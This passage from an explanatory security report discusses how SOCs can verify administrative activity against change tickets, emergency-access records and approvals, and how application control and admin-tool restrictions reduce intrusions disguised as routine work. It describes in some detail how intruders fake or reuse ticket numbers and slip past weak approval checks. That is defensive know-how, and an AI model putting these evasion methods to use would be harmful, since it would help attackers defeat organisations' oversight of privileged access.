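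A program can do the first two steps and compare the person, server and time. The action is harder to compare because people describe changes in ordinary prose, and "routine maintenance on application servers" could cover almost anything. A language model could judge whether a description covers the action, but this would again be a judgement of plausibility, though on a narrower question and based on text the intruder probably did not write. Precise tickets reduce the judgement needed.

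Phoning an administrator is the most demanding step, and few SOCs could do it for every scheduled task. They might reserve calls for powerful accounts, important servers and tickets that match only in part. If the change system is down, the reviewer can't tell whether a ticket exists, so the alert should stay open until the search works. AIDA, the triage system tested on ALERT-BENCH, could close an alert when the evidence supported a benign explanation for the activity. Requiring a matching record would be stricter.

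### Ticket numbers quoted in a log

Some of the false explanations in Canale's experiment included ticket numbers that the story-writing model had made up. A genuine number would be little better evidence of authorization, because an intruder who can read old tickets or email can copy one from a different job.

A number that an administrator typed into an access system may not be much more reliable. Products differ in what they check before they grant the rights:

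- PIM can require a ticket number for an Azure role, but Microsoft calls this an "information-only field". PIM does not compare the number with any ticketing system.
- One Identity describes a setting in its password-management product that compares the number with a pattern. An invented number in the right format would pass.
- ManageEngine can connect its access product to its own ticketing system, and then accepts a change number only if the change has approval there.
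- Delinea's *Specify a Privilege Elevation Validator* describes a script that each customer adapts. If the script can't validate the ticket, the user does not get the extra rights.

Even an approved number shows only that somebody approved something. Google's engineers use what they call structured justification, which links an access to a specific bug, ticket or customer case that a program can look up. If a support employee opens a customer's payment details, for example, the program can check that the details belong to the customer who opened the case. Barrett and colleagues note that free-text reasons would make this much harder to automate. To check the 02:10 task the same way, a program would need the ticket to list the task's servers, people and hours in separate fields.

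A reviewer who finds a ticket number in a log should find out which system accepted it and what that system checked. If the system checked only the number's format, the number is no better evidence of authorization than the task's name.

### Evidence that the lookup helps

No published study appears to have checked a SOC's alerts against its change records and counted how many attacks and how many harmless alerts had a matching record. The figures used earlier, that a ticket would be missing in 95% of attacks and 10% of harmless cases, are therefore still assumptions.

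In the test by Moosmann and colleagues, human analysts did best on the alert they could settle by looking up an address in the database of machines. This is indirect evidence for checking authorization records, because the database is an inventory of machines, not a record of permissions.

Canale tested the small Gemini model with and without such facts. The model normally received the person's role, team, usual hours and on-call status, and whether the device was in the inventory. With these facts, 30% of the 73 simulated attacks still had an open alert after triage. Without them, 21% did, which is about seven fewer attacks, and the number of false alarms was the same. This is a large effect for a few lines of background, but it comes from one model and one simulated period. The result also does not show how well a model would use tickets, because most of the missing facts described what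 was normal for a person and only the on-call status came close to a permission.

A second test removed tables from the detection system, before any model was involved. Without the device inventory, false alerts from the method that combines weak signals rose by 64%, from 31 to 51 a day, while the share of attacks detected barely changed. The inventory helped because it linked each device to its owner. Without it, one person's laptop and account looked like two separate subjects, and both could raise an alert. The increase is therefore evidence for linking records accurately rather than for checking permissions.

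Removing the build registry, which lists approved software builds, made no measurable difference. Other logs in the simulation already recorded whether a build had passed its checks. A new record adds little if the reviewer can get the same fact elsewhere.

The most suggestive result involves an intruder using emergency access when there is no incident. After reinforcement learning, Canale's small models closed most alerts about this attack. They were told whether the person was on call, and the log entry for emergency access could name an incident, but they had no list of incidents to check it against. The missing incident is what distinguishes the intruder from the engineer, and one of Canale's ordinary detection rules comes close to checking for it with a simple lookup. The rule flags emergency access if nobody received an emergency call in the previous hour.

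There is less data from working SOCs. *CORTEX* used records of real investigations. The false-positive rate was 29.8% for a single model without tools, 24.9% for a single model that could look things up, and 14.2% when several agents with the same tools split the work. The tools the paper lists fetch logs, user records and device records, but not tickets or approvals. Access to logs alone may explain the first drop, and the division of work may explain the second.

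### Missing records

Administrators don't always record what they do. For example, the scanner at the supercomputing centre was harmless but undocumented, so a lookup would have found no permission for it.

Incomplete records first make the check more work and eventually make it useless. If 40% of legitimate changes had no ticket, instead of the 10% in the earlier example, a SOC that escalated every alert without a ticket would carry out about 400 needless investigations per 1,000 alerts instead of 100. Analysts might then learn to treat a missing ticket as normal, which would restore the intruder's advantage.

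Even a legal duty to keep records does not ensure that they are complete. NERC's *CIP-010-5*, a standard for companies that run the North American power grid, requires them to authorise changes that affect security controls on their more important systems. On the most critical systems, they must also look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days and investigate any they find. This check starts with a changed system instead of an alert, so it can find changes that set off no detection rule. However, 35 days is long compared with the three-day median for detecting an attack in Sophos' cases.

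Stradford and Miller (2026), who advise power companies, write that companies often violate the change-management standard because they treat it as an IT process rather than a formal compliance control. Configuration changes may happen daily, and each needs an entry. It is unclear how many go unrecorded, in this industry or any other.

Neither a scope check nor a second approver can replace a missing ticket. A deployment system can reduce the number of unrecorded changes by creating an entry each time it changes a computer. NERC accepts records that authorise a system to make changes automatically, so a company does not need a new approval for every update. The reviewer then has to confirm that the deployment system made the change, not a person or program imitating it.

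### Emergencies

Emergency access, often called "break-glass" access, exists because an engineer may have to act before anyone can approve a ticket. An intruder could use it to avoid that approval.

A reviewer can still look for records that a real emergency would leave, such as an open incident, an emergency call and an engineer on the roster. The scope check also works in part, because an incident affecting the mail service doesn't explain why someone opened the payroll database.

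Barrett and colleagues recommend restricting break-glass access to a small team and monitoring every use. At Google, teams typically review their own members' emergency access, for example at a weekly meeting. Teammates know the work well enough to notice "even very well-disguised actions", such as someone repeatedly accessing something they have no reason to need. A central team looks for outside intruders, because an attack may span several teams, each of which sees only one or two odd events.

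Review after the event can find an intruder but can't stop the first theft. arc42's *Least Privilege*, a guide for software architects, suggests checking that every emergency use has an approved ticket, expires automatically after perhaps four hours, and receives a completed review within about two business days. Without such limits, emergency access can become routine and the reviews a formality. The grid standard makes a narrower exception, allowing a company to skip testing a change beforehand in exceptional circumstances, but the requirement to authorise the change has no such exemption.

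A second approver, if one is available at night, can check that the emergency is real even when there is no time to examine each command.

### Real approvals for an intruder

An intruder who controls Lena's account might open a ticket, describe the planned work accurately, and activate the necessary role. The scope check then detects nothing, because the intruder has written the permission to fit the action. If the organisation doesn't require approval, all the records are genuine and their fields match the activity.

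Requiring a second approver addresses this problem directly. Tenable's *5.3.5 (L1) Ensure approval is required for Privileged Role Administrator activation*, a configuration check for Entra ID, explains that approval makes it harder for an attacker to raise a compromised account to the highest privilege level. However, approval protects only role activation, so an intruder who can assign the role directly may avoid it.

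The approver faces the same difficulty as the SOC reviewer. A request from Lena's account to update some servers sounds reasonable, and an approver who judges only the request will probably accept it. Calling Lena's desk phone would take a minute and could expose the intruder.

Approvers may also find it hard to refuse. Barrett and colleagues describe an engineer who does not want to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing at their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit some approvals. The timing of an approval can also be a clue, and one of Canale's behaviour baselines flags approvals that come unusually fast or slowly.

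An intruder who controls many of the organisation's computers may also control the second approver's. For very risky operations, Google's engineers propose also sending the request to the administrator's phone and waiting for confirmation. This resembles the reviewer's call to Lena, but it happens before the action. It protects against compromised workstations but not against a dishonest administrator, who would confirm the request. Combining it with approval by a second person covers most of both risks.

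Ordinary MFA is a weaker substitute. Microsoft notes that PIM may not prompt users who have already passed MFA in the same session, so an intruder who has taken over that session might not be prompted. Once a role is active, the user can use it from a different device unless other rules prevent this. A record that Lena activated the role on her company laptop therefore doesn't show that the later commands came from that laptop.

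The authorization records also need protection. If the domain administrators whose activity is being checked also control the ticketing system, an intruder with Lena's account may be able to edit a ticket or approve it under another name. Checking against a copy that those administrators cannot change would be safer.

### Actions beyond the permission

An administrator with a valid ticket can do more than the ticket allows, and so can an intruder who waits for that administrator to start work. The right defence is to check each action against the ticket's scope, which requires a log that records individual actions. If a ticket covers an update and the administrator's account also copies the password database, the ticket doesn't authorize the copying, however normal the session looks.

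A second approver helps less, because most approvals cover access rather than each use of it. In *PIM*, a discussion on Microsoft's community forum, Fernando-Ribeiro asked how to require separate approval for sensitive actions after a user had activated a role. Someone replied that PIM alone cannot enforce this. Approvers would have a much clearer idea of what they were permitting if they approved one specific action through a narrow tool.

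The hardest case is an intruder who uses Lena's account on the right server, during the approved hours, for something the ticket loosely describes. All the records match, and the approver did nothing wrong. The reviewer can discover the intrusion only by examining what the new task does or by asking Lena, who would know she had not created it.

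## Restricting administrative tools so that fewer intrusions can pass as normal work

Besides looking up permissions to settle individual alerts, an organisation can decide in advance which people, computers and applications may use a tool, so that fewer alerts have an innocent explanation. If only the IT department may run PsExec and it appears on a payroll clerk's computer, either someone has broken the rule or an intruder has gained access.

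In an invented example, a company gets 1,000 alerts a year about a remote-command tool on ordinary staff computers, and 2 of them are attacks. The company bans the tool there, and administrators move their work to a few approved machines. If the 2 attacks still happen and habit and error still cause 10 harmless alerts a year, 17% of alerts are attacks instead of 0.2%, and analysts can easily investigate all 12.

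Either of the two attackers could adapt by first taking over an approved machine. The attack would then not trigger these alerts and would be as hard to recognise as before.

One rule could remove most of the ambiguity from the 02:10 task. CISA and its partner agencies advise that accounts with domain administrator rights should sign in only to domain controllers. Lena Roth's account created the task on an application server. If the rule had been enforced, Windows would have refused the sign-in, and Lena would have used a separate account with rights over only the application servers. An intruder would then have needed that second account, and a task created with it would have been just as ambiguous.

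### Application control by publisher, folder or file contents

Application control means the operating system enforces rules about which programs may run. Windows has two built-in versions, AppLocker and App Control for Business. Microsoft no longer actively develops AppLocker, the older version, according to CloudInfra's *Configure App Control for Business In Intune*. Microsoft recommends App Control for Business, which applies to the whole device regardless of who is signed in.

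An allow list lets a program run only if a rule approves it, while a block list stops only the programs it names. Rules can identify a program in several ways.

| Rule based on | Disguise it removes | Disguise it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's signature | Malware with a system program's name | The publisher's own dual-use tools |
| Folder | A program in a temporary or public folder | A program in an approved folder that users can write to |
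| Hash, a fingerprint of the file's contents | Any file that differs from the approved one | Misuse of the approved file |

Volt Typhoon's relay program, named WmiPrvSE.exe, would normally have failed a publisher or hash rule. The altered SolarWinds component would have passed a publisher rule, and it would have passed a hash rule once an administrator approved the update.

For folder rules, App Control checks that only administrators can write to the folder, but this does not stop an intruder who already has administrator rights. Hash rules are the strictest but need the most work, since every update changes the file. Microsoft recommends publisher or hash rules for organisations following Australia's government standard.

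A policy that covers only programs misses malicious libraries. In the test of an infrastructure operator that CISA described in November 2024, the testers planted libraries for legitimate scheduled tasks to load, so checking the tasks' names would not have helped. A rule that also covered libraries might have blocked the planted libraries, provided it did not trust their folder or signer.

Organisations can save work by trusting whatever their software-deployment system installs. For example, according to Microsoft, its management service Intune can tag the applications it deploys so that App Control approves them automatically. But an intruder who controls the deployment system can get malware approved the same way.

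### Microsoft's list of programs to block

A rule that trusts all Microsoft-signed software allows many of the tools that intruders use to live off the land. Organisations still need to trust much of this software. LimaCharlie's *Application Control*, a vendor's page, describes an option to trust Microsoft-signed software so that Windows keeps working.

Microsoft therefore publishes a list of legitimate programs, many of them its own, that attackers can misuse to run code an application-control policy would otherwise stop. Its examples include PowerShell, the script runner wscript and the developers' tool MSBuild, and it recommends blocking them unless the business needs them. For some programs, such as BGInfo, which displays a computer's details on its desktop background, only older versions are vulnerable.

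Blocking a listed program stops intruders from using its trusted signature as a disguise. But tools that Windows or the administrators need, such as rundll32, have to stay available. If the 02:10 task had tried to start a blocked tool, the tool would not have run, and the failed attempt would have been a useful alert.

Small mistakes can weaken the list. Varonis' *Copy-Paste Pitfalls* (2025) found that Microsoft's suggested AppLocker rules set a version limit of 65355 instead of 65535, so they missed programs with version numbers above that limit. Block rules also often rely on the original name stored inside a file. An intruder who edits that name would get the file past a block list on its own, though a strict allow list of signed programs would still stop it.

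### Remote commands, PowerShell and remote support

Microsoft Defender's attack surface reduction rules can also block certain kinds of behaviour. One rule stops programs from starting through PsExec or WMI, the Windows interface for managing computers. This removes one way for an intruder to look like an administrator working remotely, but the intruder can still use Remote Desktop or create a scheduled task from another machine.

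In two of CISA's tests, nobody is known to have reacted when an administrator's account ran programs on other computers. A rule that blocks programs started through WMI works even if nobody reacts, but it can break the management of computers that use Microsoft's deployment tool SCCM, which also relies on WMI.

Few organisations can ban PowerShell everywhere, but they can restrict it. Under an App Control policy, PowerShell runs untrusted scripts in a restricted mode that allows most ordinary commands but blocks direct access to many Windows functions. Another feature, Just Enough Administration, limits an account's remote session to a short list of permitted commands. Both make it harder to pass off an attack script as maintenance, but they do less against an intruder who needs only the permitted commands, for instance to list accounts or explore the network.

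CISA and its partners recommend that organisations disable every remote support product they do not need and raise an alert if someone installs one. If an organisation approves only one product, the use of any other is suspicious. An intruder who uses the approved product will still look like routine support, unless the organisation also limits which vendor account or server the product may connect to.

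### Dedicated administrator workstations

A dedicated administrator workstation is a computer used only for privileged work, not for email or web browsing. Once administrators have these workstations, servers can refuse their sign-ins from any other computer. The joint guidance suggests starting with the people who manage Active Directory.

This would have made Volt Typhoon's usual method much harder, because an administrator's stolen password would not have been enough to reach the domain controller.

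An intruder on an administrator's workstation can still pass convincingly as the administrator, because the logs show the right person on the right machine. At the infrastructure operator, CISA's testers reached every administrator workstation they targeted through an SCCM server, and they kept that access for several weeks. An organisation therefore leaves a way in if it buys separate workstations for administrators but manages them from the same server as everyone else's computers.

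Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) describes a smaller version of the same idea, in which Windows 11 grants administrator rights only when a task needs them. Malware can then no longer quietly use the signed-in user's administrator rights, although that user may still be persuaded to approve a prompt.

### Consent and sign-in rules for cloud applications

An Entra ID administrator can stop employees from approving new applications, or let them approve only low-risk permissions for verified publishers. Other requests go to an administrator. This stops an intruder who can deceive an ordinary employee, as the fake support callers did in the Salesforce thefts, but not an administrator.

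If employees can't consent to applications themselves, an administrator can still be deceived by an application's name, and applications that already have approval, as Drift did, are unaffected. Limiting employees' consent would not have been enough in the January 2024 attack on Microsoft, because the intruders used an old application with elevated access to grant new permissions.

Sign-in rules for service principals deal with stolen credentials more directly. The organisation lists the network addresses from which an application may connect, and Entra ID rejects the credential from any other address. CISA's red team has never seen an organisation use these rules, so adopting them may be a large, cheap improvement for many organisations.

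The list of approved addresses has to be narrow. CISA and its partners warn against approving whole ranges that belong to hosting and cloud companies, because anyone can rent an address there. The intruder who used Drift's credential at Cloudflare came from an Amazon address, which a broad rule might have accepted.

Entra ID's sign-in rules also cover only applications that an organisation has registered in its own tenant. They would not have stopped the theft through ConnectWise's backup service, which belonged to an outside vendor. Customers depended on the vendor to protect its credential and on quick revocation. According to Expert Insights, the two organisations CISA tested in 2026 had immature procedures for revoking stolen tokens, and an intruder could still have access to the cloud after being removed from the network.

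Microsoft's *Who, not just what* (2026) describes how Azure Policy, which enforces an organisation's rules for its cloud resources, can restrict a change according to who makes it. In principle, a company could let its deployment system make a change but refuse the same change from a person's account. An intruder would then need the deployment system's credential to make that change.

### What governments recommend

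CISA's joint guide from February 2024 is still the main guidance on living off the land. The Australian copy lists 8 February 2024 as its last update, and no later version seems to have appeared.

The agencies also recommend choosing a minimal set of administrative tools, logging their use in detail, and blocking or raising alerts on all others. They expect an allow list to channel activity through "a narrow path that is easier to monitor", the same argument as for the 12 alerts. They advise removing software that a computer does not need.

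These recommendations deserve some weight because they come from agencies that have investigated real intrusions and attacked many networks themselves. But the agencies do not report how many intrusions any measure prevented or how much it improved analysts' decisions.

Australia's Essential Eight is more specific. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, publishes these eight security measures, which include application control and restricted administrator privileges. Each measure has maturity levels from 0 to 3. Many government bodies have had to reach at least Level 2 since July 2022.

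In November 2023 ASD raised the requirements because intruders were increasingly using legitimate tools already present on the systems they attacked. Level 2 began to require Microsoft's block list, previously required only for Level 3, and a yearly review of the application-control rules.

Level 2 still leaves a gap for disguised intrusions. In the list of requirements that Microsoft reproduces, application control extends to internet-facing servers at Level 2, but to other servers only at Level 3. An organisation can therefore meet Level 2 without application control on a domain controller or an internal application server, like the one in the 02:10 example.

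### How many organisations comply

ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) reports adoption rates for Australian federal bodies, based on a survey that 94% of them answered.

| Reached Level 2 or higher | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application control | 57% | 36% | 48% |
| Restricted administrator privileges | 40% | 31% | 46% |
| All eight measures | 25% | 15% | 22% |

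ASD attributes the fall in application control after 2023 to stricter requirements. Under the new standard, adoption rose by 12 percentage points in a year, but about half of these bodies still fell short. The bodies assessed themselves, and ASD lets them count alternative measures that give equivalent protection.

The survey measures adoption of application control but does not compare intrusions at organisations with and without it. Even that comparison might mislead, because organisations that adopt one control probably have better security in other ways too. A better test would introduce a rule at randomly chosen sites and count the intrusions, harmless alerts and missed attacks at sites with and without it.

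CISA's test of the infrastructure operator provides a little direct evidence. An employee ran two malicious files, and a technical control that CISA does not name stopped both. The testers then found another way in.

Later adoption figures may be harder to compare because ASD launched a successor to the Essential Eight on 15 October 2026. The new framework, ASD Essentials, has separate chapters for office IT, industrial systems and cloud services, and ASD is keeping both frameworks during the transition. iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years* had reported the coming change in June.

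The new framework gives organisations more freedom in how they reach a result, which some had wanted. Queensland decided to judge controls by their effectiveness because of the old model's "lack of flexibility", according to the Queensland Government's *Essential Eight guideline*. In Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026), Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, thinks whether security works is a better question than whether someone ticked a box, "but someone has to answer it", and qualified assessors are scarce. For disguised intrusions, a fixed requirement to block certain tools has the advantage that an outsider can check whether it is met.

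### Broken software and exceptions that accumulate

Any strict rule will eventually block something people need, so administrators usually run a new rule in audit mode first, which records what the rule would have blocked. KBY Technologies' *Defender ASR Rules*, a guide from November 2026, recommends turning on blocking for one rule and one group of computers at a time, with exclusions for each rule and a way to undo the change.

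A month in audit mode won't reveal a program that the finance department runs once a year. Also, if an intruder is already in the network, a list that approves everything seen during the audit may approve the intruder's tools. This is a concern with groups that stay in networks for years.

Each exception to a restriction gives an intruder's use of the tool a possible innocent explanation again. The joint guidance describes administrators who worry that security software will block their tools and ask for configurations that allow them. An exception for one administrator on one server does little harm, but an exception for everybody makes suspicious use as hard to judge as it was before the restriction. Exceptions need an owner and an expiry date, and somebody has to spend time reviewing them.

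Old systems make it harder to restrict administrative tools. In ASD's survey, 59% of bodies reported that outdated technology had affected their ability to implement the Essential Eight, down from 71% the year before. Only 45% gave administrators and other privileged users tailored training every year.

The SOC may also miss much of the benefit if it never sees what the rules block. LimaCharlie (2026) points out that application control is often a separate product that keeps its records in its own console. LimaCharlie sells an alternative, but the complaint is reasonable because a blocked attempt to run a forbidden tool is among the more informative alerts an analyst can get.

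Legitimate automation needs its own permissions. CISA and its partners recommend defining when each automated account may be used, which computers it may connect from and to, and which accounts it may affect. A backup account that signs in to the wrong server then stands out, but an intruder who uses that account to copy the usual data at the usual hour does not.

AI coding agents fit these limits badly because their work varies from day to day. An agent may need PowerShell, MSBuild and an interpreter such as Python, and an approved interpreter can run any script the agent or an intruder has just written. Exempting developers' computers from the rules would make those computers attractive targets. Leaving the whole problem to triage is also a poor option, because Intezer reports a rapid rise in AI-related alerts. A better compromise is to isolate the agents, as Fishbein recommends, and keep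 the ban everywhere else.

Microsoft has begun to restrict AI agents themselves. KBY Technologies' *Intune Software Compliance Policy for AI Agents* describes a preview feature that marks a Windows computer as non-compliant if it has an unapproved AI application. Entra ID can then deny that computer access to company data. The feature does not limit the commands that an approved agent runs.

### Hutchins' case for prevention, and the need for detection

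In *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026), Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argues that the defences that stop even the fastest attacks need no AI. He rejects security companies' common argument that AI has made attacks so fast that only AI can respond in time. He argues that automated attacks are old and that language models are slow compared with the SQL Slammer worm, which in 2003 doubled its number of victims every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes.

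flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* lists the defences Hutchins recommends: protecting stored credentials, giving each computer its own local administrator password, dividing the network into segments, changing credentials regularly, and quarantining computers automatically. The reply agrees with that advice but objects to the evidence. Hutchins accepts CrowdStrike's figures for how quickly intruders move to a second computer (29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest), yet dismisses the same company's figure of 89% for AI-enabled attacks, which comes from the same data.

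The main argument holds despite this objection, because a rule that refuses a stolen password works equally well against a person, a script or an AI agent, whereas even the good SOC in CISA's 2026 tests needed minutes to isolate a computer. Hutchins' belief that most attackers have not adopted generative AI may become outdated sooner. The ConnectWise theft, which Microsoft attributes to a group using AI agents, happened only a month later.

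Speed is a poor guide to disguised intrusions, though. Worms like Slammer did not imitate administrators, and Volt Typhoon was in no hurry. The better reason for prevention here is that a technical rule applies however plausible an explanation sounds. Windows blocks a forbidden program even if the task that runs it has a reassuring name. That name might still persuade the person who grants exceptions. A speaker quoted by SC Media said that one phone call to the right person had been enough "to get around zero trust", an approach that checks every access request wherever it comes from.

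Prevention also cannot replace detection, because each of these controls still lets some intrusions pass as normal work. Automatic quarantine, one of Hutchins' recommendations, can start only after an attack is detected. The joint guidance warns that no solution is foolproof and lists its detection recommendations before its prevention recommendations.

CISA's tests support using both restrictions and detection. The infrastructure operator relied too heavily on endpoint detection and had too few barriers within its network, while Organisation B's quick detection did not protect its staff email. SC Media reports that Hutchins has worked with companies receiving 300,000 alerts a day, and that he wants better alerts and filters for routine events. Restricting the tools would help by leaving fewer routine events to filter.
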